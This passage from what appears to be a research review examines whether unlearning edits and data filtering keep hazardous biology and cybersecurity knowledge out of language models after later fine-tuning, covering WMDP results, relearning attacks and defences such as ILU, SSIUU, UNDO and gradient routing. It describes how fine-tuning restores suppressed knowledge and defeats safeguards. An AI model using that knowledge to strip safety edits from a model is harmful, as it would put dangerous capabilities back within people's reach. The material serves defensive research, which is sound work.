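The MMLU average can also fail to reflect harm to knowledge close to the forget set, since it may barely change when RMU damages a model's knowledge of virology. Some WMDP questions may need only ordinary virology. If the mathematics training repaired that damage, it would have raised the hazard score somewhat without restoring anything dangerous. Harmless questions close in meaning to the hazardous ones, like those Diamant and colleagues wrote, would help measure this effect, but the project did not include any.

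Why the score rose may not matter much to a developer. Of the six models, only GradDiff clearly regained harmless abilities from the mathematics training, and its hazard score rose at the same time. Repairing such a model would produce one that again answered more than half of the hazardous questions correctly. But developers are unlikely to release a model that fails every test, so this case provides little evidence about repairs to the more selective edits they would use.

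### Choosing an answer and writing one

The mathematics project scored its multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the four options and taking the highest as the model's answer. The models did not have to write out their choices, so a model's score on such a test can rise even if it still writes nonsense.

Two of the six did. The NPO and NPO-ILU versions wrote incoherent text, although the mathematics training had raised their hazard scores by 22.5 and 17.1 points. The researcher interprets the NPO-ILU version's rise as a change in which option ranked highest rather than genuine recovery.

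Fan and colleagues show how NPO can produce this split. In their tests, it pushed the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D close to zero and made them almost identical, while meaningless fragments of text got much higher scores. The choice of letter then depends on very small differences. Later training could raise the right letter's score slightly above the others without improving the model's ability to write a sentence.

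The researcher's conclusion is slightly too strong, though. If the mathematics training had reshuffled the options at random, the score would have stayed near 25%, but the NPO-ILU version reached 44.3%. The biology part of WMDP has too many questions for a 19-point gap to be luck. Unless the wording of the options revealed the answers, some information about the right answers must have affected the model's choices. The score overstates what the model could tell a user, but it is a sign that the edit left knowledge behind.

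Hu and colleagues found the same difference between multiple-choice and written answers when they tested RMU on Zephyr. The edit lowered the multiple-choice score from 51.8% to 30.9%, and training on background reading raised it to 48.1%, which recovered about 83% of the loss. The average grade for written answers fell from 5.92 to 1.89 after the edit and rose to 2.24 after the training, which recovered only 9% of the loss. Most of the written answers after the training just repeated the same fragment of text.

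A developer who looked at only one of these tests would badly misjudge the model, because the multiple-choice score suggests that the edit almost completely failed, while the written answers suggest that it held. Hu and colleagues also tried later training tailored to RMU, which raised the average written grade to 4.84. The model had therefore retained the knowledge when its written score was low but had been unable to express it.

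The mathematics project also examined the models' written reasoning. Its main check came after a different intervention, which directly altered the models' internal representations. When this intervention changed a model's answer to a question, the researcher checked whether the written reasoning supported the correct option. For comparison, the researcher did the same for questions the model had answered correctly both before and after the intervention.

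| Model and type of answer | Sound reasoning | Correct option without support | Contradictory or incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, changed | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, changed | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The reasoning was sound for only 40% to 47% of the changed answers, and for only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been right all along. In the unedited model, about 7% of the answers were contradictory. Much of the incoherence therefore comes from the original edit and is weak evidence about the recovery.

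These percentages can't simply be applied to the 92% recovered share after mathematics training. The researcher's further check after that training showed a similar pattern, but it was smaller, and the person judging the answers knew which model had written them. Both checks used small samples. They give good reason to distrust the multiple-choice figure as a measure of usable knowledge, but they don't show precisely how to correct it.

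Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about unlearning tests in general. They put the WMDP questions to edited models in three forms and found that the form could drastically change how well a method appeared to work. A score from one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that an edit or a repair has worked. Written answers matter most for judging what a user could learn from the model, but multiple-choice answers are often better at detecting knowledge that doesn't yet show up in the model's written answers.

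### What a WMDP score cannot show

A model that returns to its original WMDP score has not necessarily regained dangerous knowledge, because some of the questions are harmless. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (2026)* reports that human raters judged 20 of a sample of 128 WMDP questions on computer security not to be dangerous. These tended to be the more basic questions, which a model is more likely to get right.

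Many questions also test knowledge outside the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any distinctive word from each correct answer appeared anywhere in the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. An edit that lowers the computer security score to chance has probably suppressed much knowledge outside those texts. When the score returns, some of the recovered knowledge may be ordinary knowledge that the edit should have left alone.

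The models are also small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion weights. A larger model might keep hazardous and harmless knowledge further apart, which would make it easier to repair one without the other. It might also store the same knowledge in more places, which would make a thorough edit harder. The experiments on Zephyr and Llama can't distinguish between these possibilities.

None of these researchers measured real-world harm. The original versions of these models are freely available, so an edited copy that regains its old score gives the public nothing it didn't already have. Doshi and Stickland wrote in 2024 that they knew of no deployed system that relied on the methods they tested. The danger would come from a much more capable model whose developer had relied on such an edit to keep it safe and then trained it further.

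## Tests of edits designed to survive later training

Later training restored hazardous knowledge to most of the edited versions of Zephyr and Llama, but few of those edits were designed to withstand it. Wang and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods treat the edit as the last change to a model, whereas developers usually adapt the model afterwards. Several groups have since designed edits to survive later training. Restoration is a flaw of particular edits if some of these hold, but probably a flaw of editing itself if none do. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) still describes the underlying mechanism as poorly understood, so for now the answer has to come from tests.

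Some of these tests train the edited model on harmless text, as a developer would in a repair, while others train it on part of the forget set, as an adversary might. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a "safety regime", where the danger is accidental, and a "security regime", where someone is trying to undo the edit. A defence that fails in the security regime can still be good enough for a repair.

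### Training an edit to hold across harmless tasks

Invariant LLM unlearning, or ILU, adds a penalty to an existing edit such as RMU or NPO:

total loss = unlearning loss + λ × (slope of the harmless-task loss)²

The slope is how fast the loss on some harmless task changes when the model's output is multiplied by a number *w* and *w* moves away from 1, its value in normal use. If the slope is zero, training on that task creates no pressure to change the model in this respect, so later training on such tasks should disturb the edit less. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method works a little better than one might expect, given that the slope captures only one of the many ways in which training can change a model.

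Wang and colleagues tested ILU with the same six harmless tasks that had restored hazardous knowledge to the RMU version of Zephyr. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after the edit and during later training, averaged over the six tasks. Before the edit, Zephyr scored 64% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 72%.

| Model and edit | Hazardous biology | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
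| Zephyr, RMU | 32% → 58% | 81% |
| Zephyr, RMU with ILU | 32% → 35% | 9% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 48% → 53% | 31% |
| Zephyr, NPO with ILU | 44% → 44% | 0% |
| Llama, NPO | 27% → 39% | 27% |
| Llama, LAT | 28% → 36% | 18% |
| Llama, TAR | 28% → 30% | 5% |
| Llama, NPO with ILU | 27% → 30% | 7% |

LAT (latent adversarial training) disturbs the model's internal representations during the edit, so the edit has to work despite these disturbances. TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards) simulates later training during the edit and adjusts the edit to withstand it. TAR did about as well as ILU but took 124 hours of computing, compared with two for ILU.

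The penalty used only the mathematics task, yet ILU's unlearning survived later training on the other five tasks just as well. Adding more tasks to the penalty did not improve this. Using the forget set as the task worked less well, probably because the unlearning loss and the penalty then conflict.

These are the best published results for harmless later training, but Wang and colleagues measured MMLU only before that training, so they can't rule out that a loss of general ability kept some hazard scores low. A complete collapse is unlikely, because the models learned the new tasks well. The independent mathematics project also found much larger recovered shares in published ILU models, although mathematics should have been ILU's easiest test.

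Wang and colleagues also compared the direction each edit moved the weights with the direction later training moved them. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It was −0.41 for NPO, so later training partly reversed the edit, and 0.09 for NPO with ILU. The sign, which was missing from Kodama and colleagues' measurements in small networks, is evidence against aimless drift. But it doesn't show that shared features caused the reversal, because in Harvey and Stone's geometric account, training on any new task starts by bringing the weights closer to their original position. Wang and colleagues also report a cosine of −0.92 between the NPO edit and ordinary fine-tuning of the original model, which is puzzling because they describe mathematics and the forget set as nearly at right angles in the space of weights.

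ILU gave less protection when the later training used the removed material. On Zephyr, the hazard score of the RMU version returned all the way to 64%. With ILU it rose from 32% to 46%, a recovered share of 44%. Another defence, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the model's behaviour. It did better here, with a rise from 34% to 40%. Wang and colleagues did not report its results on the six harmless tasks.

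### Neurons that mask knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, argue that common edits leave the knowledge in place and train other neurons to suppress it. They calculated each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer:

influence = neuron's activation × rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation

A neuron with positive influence supports the answer, and one with negative influence works against it. If an edit erased the knowledge, the positive influences should shrink. For most methods, the negative influences grew by more than the positive ones shrank.

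The middle layers of the network showed a similar pattern. A model without the knowledge should favour the right answer over a random wrong one half of the time, but several layers of a GradDiff model favoured it only about 20% of the time. Those layers still held information that distinguished the right answer from the wrong one, but they favoured the wrong one.

The defence, SSIUU, adds a penalty that stops negative influences from growing, so the edit must weaken the neurons that support the answer. Yang and colleagues tested it on facts about celebrities, not on hazardous knowledge, in two models with 3 billion weights each. They trained the edited models on either harmless instructions or a small part of the forget set, then asked about forgotten facts that this training had left out. The table shows the highest share of these facts that each model answered correctly at any point.

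| Model and edit | After harmless instructions | After part of the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, GradDiff | 33% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2, NPO | 19% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2, RMU | 14% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2, SSIUU | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5, GradDiff | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5, NPO | 18% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5, RMU | 24% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5, SSIUU | 13% | 5% |

SSIUU is built on GradDiff and clearly improved on it when the training used removed material. The results from harmless training are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues counted only facts that the edited model had got wrong, so every score started at zero and could only rise. Each question had three options, so a model that began to answer at random would reach 33%, and none of the harmless-training scores in the table is higher. Gradient ascent on Qwen showed the clearest sign of real recovery, reaching 64%.

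On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, SSIUU and GradDiff scored almost the same after harmless training. The score for overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 17.8 to 21.1 with SSIUU and from 19.3 to 21.0 with GradDiff. After training on part of the forget set, it reached 31.8 with SSIUU and 45.4 with GradDiff. One method can therefore hold up much better than another against training on removed material without holding up better against training on harmless text.

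SSIUU also did less damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. The edited Qwen model answered 76% of the questions about that knowledge, compared with 62% after GradDiff. A developer would therefore have less to repair, which may matter more to them than the difference in durability.

### Block re-editing and relearning delay

Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, look for the mask in whole layers instead of single neurons. They suspect that an ordinary edit changes a few "cover layers", which then shield the rest of the network from further editing. Their method, KUnBR, uses the size of each layer's gradient on the forget set to estimate how much of the targeted knowledge the layer holds. After a first GradDiff edit, it moves the blocks of layers estimated to hold the most of that knowledge into a copy of the unedited model and edits them again while the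 other layers stay fixed. The copy has no cover layers, so the second edit has to change the blocks themselves.

Guo and colleagues tested KUnBR with Deeb and Roger's design, which retrains a model on part of the forget set and tests it on the rest. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, retraining after KUnBR raised the WMDP score from 29.2% to 38.8%, recovering about a quarter of what the edit had removed. Retraining after GradDiff alone raised it from 30.5% to 62.4%, recovering about nine tenths. The advantage was smaller on Zephyr, where retraining recovered 54% after KUnBR and 78% after GradDiff. KUnBR also seems sensitive to how it divides the model into blocks. On a test about the dates of historical events, the score after retraining ranged from 15% to 50% depending on the number and choice of blocks. Guo and colleagues did not test harmless later training.

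Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure how slowly a network relearns the forget set:

delay = sum over training steps of (error on the forget set at that step − lowest error the network can reach)

The delay grows if the network improves more slowly, but also if it starts from a worse position, so a badly damaged network can score well. In tests on image classifiers, networks edited with an older method, SALUN, had a long delay but did poorly on the pictures they were supposed to still classify correctly.

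Tran and Woo's own edit raises the loss on the forget set, mixes noise into the weights and trains on the retain set to preserve the rest. It resembles Siddiqui and colleagues' defence based on weight distance. In classifiers, it delayed relearning for a long time and kept accuracy close to that of a reference model. In an image generator that had unlearned nudity, all six versions with the new components relearned slightly faster than the edits they were meant to improve. Tran and Woo suspect the training algorithm was the cause, because their theory assumes a simpler one than image generators need. They tested no language models, and all the relearning used the removed data itself, so the results have little bearing on repair.

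### Copying an edited model into fresh weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tests most directly whether editing an existing model is what lets removed knowledge return. The researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly, which made the edit ideal as judged by behaviour alone. Yet when both models were later trained on Korean, the edited one learned it much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model did. The same pattern appeared in models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

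The problem was therefore in the old weights, which retained knowledge of Korean even after a perfect match in outputs. This is good evidence that restoration is not just a result of badly designed edits, at least for edits that correct a trained model's outputs.

A developer who had a reference model would not need an edit, so the researchers next used ordinary edited models as teachers. The new networks again relearned more slowly than the edited models they copied, in some cases nearly as slowly as the reference model. This result agrees with Kodama and colleagues' results for distillation in small networks.

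Training a new network takes a lot of computing. UNDO, a version that needs less, damages the edited model by shrinking its weights and adding noise, then repairs it by training it to copy the undamaged edited model. More damage gives more protection but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched the reference model's resistance using 60% to 80% of the computing needed for retraining.

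UNDO therefore includes a repair that does not restore the removed knowledge. Ko and colleagues' repair brought back harmful answers when it matched the original model's probabilities, but UNDO trains a copy to match the edited model, which no longer gives the unwanted answers. However, the copy can learn only what the edited model retains, so if the edit has destroyed knowledge of ordinary virology, the developer will have to restore it in some other way.

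UNDO did less well on WMDP. It slowed the return of hazardous biology and computer security knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. But the MMLU score fell by about 5 points on average, and other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. The researchers blame the small amount of text they used for copying, a tiny fraction of the original model's training text. Another possible reason is that harmless and hazardous biology are harder to separate than English and Korean.

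All the relearning tests used the removed material, and harmless text would presumably be gentler.

### The limits of slowing later training

Rosati and colleagues analyse defences as attempts to slow later training. The number of training steps a model needs depends on how far its weights are from weights that suit the new task, and on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the slope changes as the weights change. High curvature forces training to take small steps, because large ones overshoot. They see little promise in increasing the distance, since a trained language model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, which leaves curvature as the factor for a defence to increase.

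They prove that a developer can rewrite a model's weights to raise the curvature as far as they like without changing the model's answers. In their experiments, ordinary training then ruined the model before the hazardous knowledge could return. But the method resists training on any data, so it would also block a harmless repair. They also prove that an adversary with enough knowledge can restore fast training, though this makes the model larger, and that the same is true for a broad class of defences that work by slowing training.

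The paper also compares nine existing edits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, including RMU, NPO and TAR. The researchers trained each edited model on removed material under a range of ordinary training conditions, and all nine scored above 60% on hazardous biology under at least one condition. TAR would have looked successful if tested only under the gentlest condition, where its score rose from 29% to 31%, but it passed 60% under the other four.

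In the comparison, the unedited Llama model's score also rose, from 48% to more than 60%. The training evidently taught new material, so a score of 60% doesn't prove that an edit had left the knowledge in the model. The comparison also leaves out ILU, SSIUU, KUnBR and UNDO. The proof concerns defences that make training slow. It doesn't show that developers can't remove knowledge, so that a model would have to learn it again from new data, however fast it trained.

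### Why safety and general ability both need tracking

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, present a framework that tests a model at regular intervals during later training instead of only before and after. At each point it calculates:

score = (1 − accuracy on hazardous biology) × average accuracy on general tests

The score's first factor is the safety curve and its second is the ability curve. The model's overall result is the average score over the whole run.

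A model edited with TAR shows why both scores are necessary. Its safety averaged 0.917, but random guessing on four-option questions would give 0.75. A model can score above that only if it avoids the right answers or fails to give usable ones. Its general ability averaged 0.144, below the level of guessing, so the model had almost certainly stopped working. TAR came last of the eleven models, with an overall result of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. The version of TAR that Wang and colleagues tested still scored 58.6% on MMLU before later training, so the collapse may be specific to one version or to the harsher training.

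Averaging safety and ability separately over a training run can also hide the fact that a model never had both at once. In an invented example, a model scores 0.9 on safety and 0.2 on ability in the first half of a run, and the reverse in the second half. Each score averages 0.55, which looks tolerable, but the product of the two is 0.18 at every point. Dahlgren and Muhamed also found that models sometimes recovered temporarily partway through training, which a test at the end would miss.

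The combined score is a poor measure of how well an edit lasts, though. An undefended Llama model scored 0.316, almost the same as the 0.321 of a Llama model with LAT, and each test had only 100 questions. A small model that never learned much hazardous biology can also score well. The separate curves for general ability and safety are more informative about a repair than their product, because a successful repair would raise general ability while safety stayed level. Dahlgren and Muhamed's published runs all simulate an adversary, but researchers could use the same framework with harmless text.

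### Protection against accidental restoration

A defence that fails against an adversary may still work in a repair. An adversary can choose the training data, try many conditions and keep the best result, whereas a developer repairing a model is not trying to bring the hazardous knowledge back. TAR, for example, failed in Rosati and colleagues' comparison but held almost completely through Wang and colleagues' six harmless tasks.

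Few of these papers test accidental restoration. Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested it, as did Peleg and colleagues for JensUn++. But none of them tried the most awkward case for a safety edit, in which a developer trains the model on harmless biology to restore biology knowledge it has lost.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It compares K-FADE, a new editing method, with earlier methods after further training on Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers from the WMDP retain set, and a little of the removed material. Training on Wikipedia text alone returned models edited with the earlier methods to their original hazard scores. K-FADE was the most resistant, but the hazardous knowledge still came back after training on related documents. The paper concludes that none of the methods was robust.

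Nobody appears to have run the same test on ILU. With RMU on Zephyr, ILU's recovered share was 9% after training on unrelated tasks and 44% after training on removed material. If recovery depends on how close the training data is to the forget set, a repair with harmless biology would probably produce a share between those two. That would be a real improvement on RMU alone, but a developer would still need to run the hazard test after a repair.

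The K-FADE paper also suggests that a developer could store the change the edit made to the weights and add it again after any later training, which takes little compute. This works only while the developer controls the model, so it cannot protect an open-weight model that other people train. It may not suit a repair either, because the stored change caused the collateral damage, and adding it again could bring the damage back.

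## Models trained without the hazardous material

Training on harmless data can restore knowledge in an edited model if the edit left that knowledge in the weights. Filtering hazardous text out of the training data should avoid this problem, because the model then has no hidden knowledge for a later repair to restore. Siddiqui and colleagues' reference model behaved this way, staying at about 50% accuracy on the forget set after further training.

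A filtered model can still learn the missing material if someone trains it on that material. Researchers often call this "recovery", the same word they use when an edited model regains what it once knew, but the two are different. Later training uncovers knowledge if the weights already held it, and teaches it if the training text supplied it. (Teaching removed knowledge to an edited model again is re-teaching. A filtered model learns it for the first time, but the effect on a hazard score is the same.)

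A developer who repairs a model with harmless text doesn't supply the hazardous facts. If a filtered model's hazard score rises only after training on the excluded material, an ordinary repair should be safe. Most published tests do train on the excluded material, though, because the researchers worry mainly about people who download an open-weight model and retrain it to give it hazardous knowledge.

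### Language models without hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model, the baseline, on unfiltered text. For the others, they left out documents related to the hazardous biology in WMDP.

Both filters started by flagging every document that contained at least two terms from a long list of specialist vocabulary. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, removing 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase. The weak filter did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. This roughly halved the share dropped from that phase, to 4.96%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

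O'Brien and colleagues also found a weakness in WMDP. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, far above chance. They therefore discarded every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a second version of the test in which the model scores each answer without being shown the others.

This weakness affects some of the evidence from edited models. In the mathematics project, for example, a model could have matched the NPO-ILU version's 44.3% just by favouring long answers, so that score is weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than it seemed. The RMU version's 69.5% is much too high to be explained this way.

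On the stricter multiple-choice questions, the filtered models did worse than the baseline but better than versions of the baseline edited with Circuit Breakers, which works much like RMU. When the answer options were not visible, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce ability outside biology.

The damage to harmless biology is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues measured it with high-school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap with WMDP. A filter is most likely to damage this kind of adjacent knowledge, which is also what a developer would most want to repair. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the filter catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so a filter that strict must also remove a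 good deal of ordinary biology.

Filters also miss some hazardous material. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. The filtered model kept its useful abilities, but its margin above chance on a test of harmful knowledge fell by only a third. The remaining margin may come from documents the classifier missed or from ordinary science that helps with the same questions. If the filter misses some hazardous documents, the model may have a little hidden knowledge.

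### Harmless training after filtering

In a separate experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models and the Circuit Breakers versions on harmless Wikipedia text for about as long as in their experiments with hazardous material. The filtered models' scores did not rise on either version of the hazard test, but the Circuit Breakers versions' scores quickly recovered.

The filtered models are a control because they had the same design and later training as the edited models. The edited models' gains therefore probably came from knowledge that the edit had left behind. Doshi and Stickland trained their edited models on general web pages without such a control, but this result makes it more likely that those models were also regaining old knowledge.

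However, Wikipedia text is an easy test for a filtered model. A developer who wanted to restore lost biology knowledge would train on biology, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test that kind of repair. Their closest experiment had a different purpose.

Researchers tested whether teaching a model false information about hazardous biology would protect it better than filtering alone. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents in two versions, one subtly wrong and the other drastically wrong. Training filtered models on these documents often raised their hazard scores, when it should have lowered them or left them unchanged.

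The documents had been rewritten to be false, so they should not have taught the models correct answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. Some true facts may also have survived the rewriting. Either way, text about biology can raise the WMDP score of a model that has little or no hidden knowledge.

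This weakens the evidence from Hu and colleagues' experiments with background reading, because some of the rise might have appeared in a filtered model too. A test of repair with harmless biology therefore needs a filtered model for comparison.

### Training on the excluded material

O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models on hazardous-biology papers. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as the best edits had withstood. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford statement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

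That description fits harmless training but is too strong for training on the excluded material, which gives the model the basis it lacked. The paper is more careful, acknowledging that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms and arguing that the harder part may be finding suitable text. The WMDP questions and documents alone cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with a summary of a relevant paper. Given the summaries, the filtered models did well. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model made it fail these questions too, so the two safeguards complement each other. A later repair would probably weaken the edit, as it did in the unfiltered model, but it would not supply the knowledge the filter had excluded.

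### Protein models without viral sequences

Developers also filter the training data of models that work with biological sequences. A protein language model trains on proteins written as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to predict hidden letters. It can help estimate how a mutation will affect a protein.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how filtering training data affects these models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, published the study in October 2026. The researchers used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At each size, they trained one model on a large public collection of proteins and others on the same collection without viral proteins. The broadest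 filter also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.006 in the smallest model and by 0.173 in the largest, so filtering had a larger effect on the largest model. The loss on other proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, so filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities.

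A second test compared the models' rankings of mutations by their effect with laboratory measurements. The larger the unfiltered model, the more accurate its rankings were. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues also tried narrower filters that excluded only some groups of viruses. In models with 650 million weights, these filters mostly affected predictions for the excluded groups and had little effect on the others. A protein model apparently learns little about one group from another. This is encouraging for repairs that use harmless sequences, although the study measured how well the models predict proteins, not whether they could help cause harm.

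Training the filtered models on the excluded viral proteins raised their average performance to that of the unfiltered models at every size. The largest model needed the most computing, which cost between 47 and 79 US dollars. Someone who has the excluded data can therefore teach a filtered model cheaply. The result is not evidence about repair with harmless data, because the training used exactly the material that the filter had kept out.

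The training also slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 in the models with 650 million weights. This increase is larger than the change caused by the filter, but far smaller than the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 that the training closed on viral proteins.

Two released biological models rely on the same kind of filtering. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. Later work suggests that filtering alone is not a lasting safeguard for such models if someone can train them on the excluded data.

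### A recovered share with nothing to recover

Maiwald and colleagues tested harmless training in a smaller experiment. They trained the largest filtered model to rank mutations in non-viral proteins, using laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the model's correlation with laboratory results then rose from 0.141 to 0.214.

Whether this counts as a large recovery depends on whether the filtered model is compared with the unfiltered one before or after both receive the same training. Before the training, the filtered model was 0.116 behind, and its rise of 0.073 equals 63% of that gap. But the unfiltered model also improved with the training, so it stayed well ahead. The table shows both comparisons for this test and for a second set of viral proteins less closely related to the training data.

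| Viral test | Gap before training | Gap to the unfiltered model as it was | Gap to the unfiltered model after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.116 | 0.043 (63% closed) | 0.091 (22% closed) |
| Second | 0.154 | 0.103 (33% closed) | 0.123 (20% closed) |

The filtered model had never trained on viral proteins, so its improvement can't have been recovered knowledge of them. Most of the improvement probably came from a general skill at ranking mutations, which helped the unfiltered model too. The remaining fifth or so is harder to explain. The filtered model may have had more room to improve. The narrower gap between the two models could also be due to chance, since there were only 18 viral measurements in the first test and 16 in the second.

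A model with nothing to recover can therefore show a recovered share of 63%. Any experiment that compares a repaired model only with an original that did not receive the repair training may mistake new learning for recovery. This concern applies less to some of the WMDP results, because the training in the protein experiment taught the task that the test measured, whereas training on school mathematics, for example, did not raise the original models' WMDP scores in Wang and colleagues' tests.

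### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering requires labels for an enormous amount of text, and it produces a single model that lacks the hazardous knowledge even for users such as hospitals and vaccine laboratories. Some researchers have therefore tried to train a model on the hazardous material but confine what it learns from that material to a known set of weights, which the developer can later delete.

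*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for training language models so that hazardous knowledge can be removed afterwards. In ordinary training, each piece of text can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that hazardous text mainly adjusts a set of weights reserved for it. The developer deletes those weights after training.

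Gradient routing can also compensate for missing labels. If a developer labels only half of the documents on a dangerous topic, those documents train one region of the network to handle it. That region then helps predict the unlabelled documents too, so the rest of the network learns less from them. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, it made gradient routing better than filtering at removing a topic when some labels were missing. When every story was labelled, filtering withstood retraining best.

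Shilov and colleagues improved the method and tested it on biology. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the removable weights. For a sample of the other articles, the researchers switched those weights off so the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles could change any of the weights.

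After deletion, the model was worse at predicting biology text than a model trained without the biology articles. It was also worse than a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although it kept more knowledge of the other three subjects. The method needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

The researchers then trained each model on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model did.

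| Model | Steps to regain biology |
|---|---|
| Edited with RMU | 50 |
| Trained without biology articles | 325 |
| Trained without biology and neighbouring subjects | 350 |
| Removable weights deleted | 350 |

By this measure, deleting the weights worked as well as never training on the material. The RMU version relearned biology seven times faster, as one would expect if its weights still held much of that knowledge. But half of the later training was on biology, so the experiment mainly measures how fast the models learn the subject, not whether harmless text would restore the knowledge.

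### Separate modules and larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects. For each restricted subject, their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer of the network. They trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. A developer could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for the public.

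To compare the versions, they converted each model's prediction loss into an amount of training:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to reach this loss ÷ ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the model is meant to keep and as low as possible for the others. It will rarely reach zero, because general knowledge of English helps predict any text.

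GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both kinds of subject, and it could produce five versions of a model in one training run, where filtering would need five. When half of the training text had no labels, GRAM held the average ratio for the restricted subjects to 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. MaxEnt, an edit applied after training, also lowered the ratio, but a little training on the restricted subjects reversed most of the effect.

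Roland and colleagues also found that, in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger filtered models fell further behind ordinary models on the excluded subjects, as they did in the protein study. This addresses a serious objection to filtering. Cloud and colleagues had suggested that a capable model might work out the missing material from general science, since much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is ordinary biology. If larger models were better at filling such gaps, filtering would have become less effective as the models grew.

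These experiments are good evidence that ordinary text is a poor substitute for specialist text, at least for models of these sizes. They are weaker evidence about models that can reason through a problem in many steps, because such a model might derive a fact it could not have predicted directly, and none of the experiments would detect that. Larger models seemed more resistant to retraining, but Roland and colleagues used the same amount of retraining text at every size, so larger models received less relative to their original training.

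### Repairs after the weights are gone

None of the three studies isolates whether harmless training after the deletion brings the removed knowledge back, which is what a developer would most need to know. Cloud and colleagues came closest because their method includes a repair. They trained a model with 700 million weights and confined what it learned from 20 virology terms to one region. Deleting that region raised the prediction loss by 1.687 on hazardous-biology papers and by 1.939 on ordinary web text, so they trained the model briefly on web text to restore its general ability.

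They then trained it on two of the hazardous-biology documents and measured the loss again. On ordinary text, the loss was only 0.032 above its original level, so about 98% of the increase was gone. On the hazardous-biology papers, it was 0.182 above its original level, so about 89% of the increase was gone.

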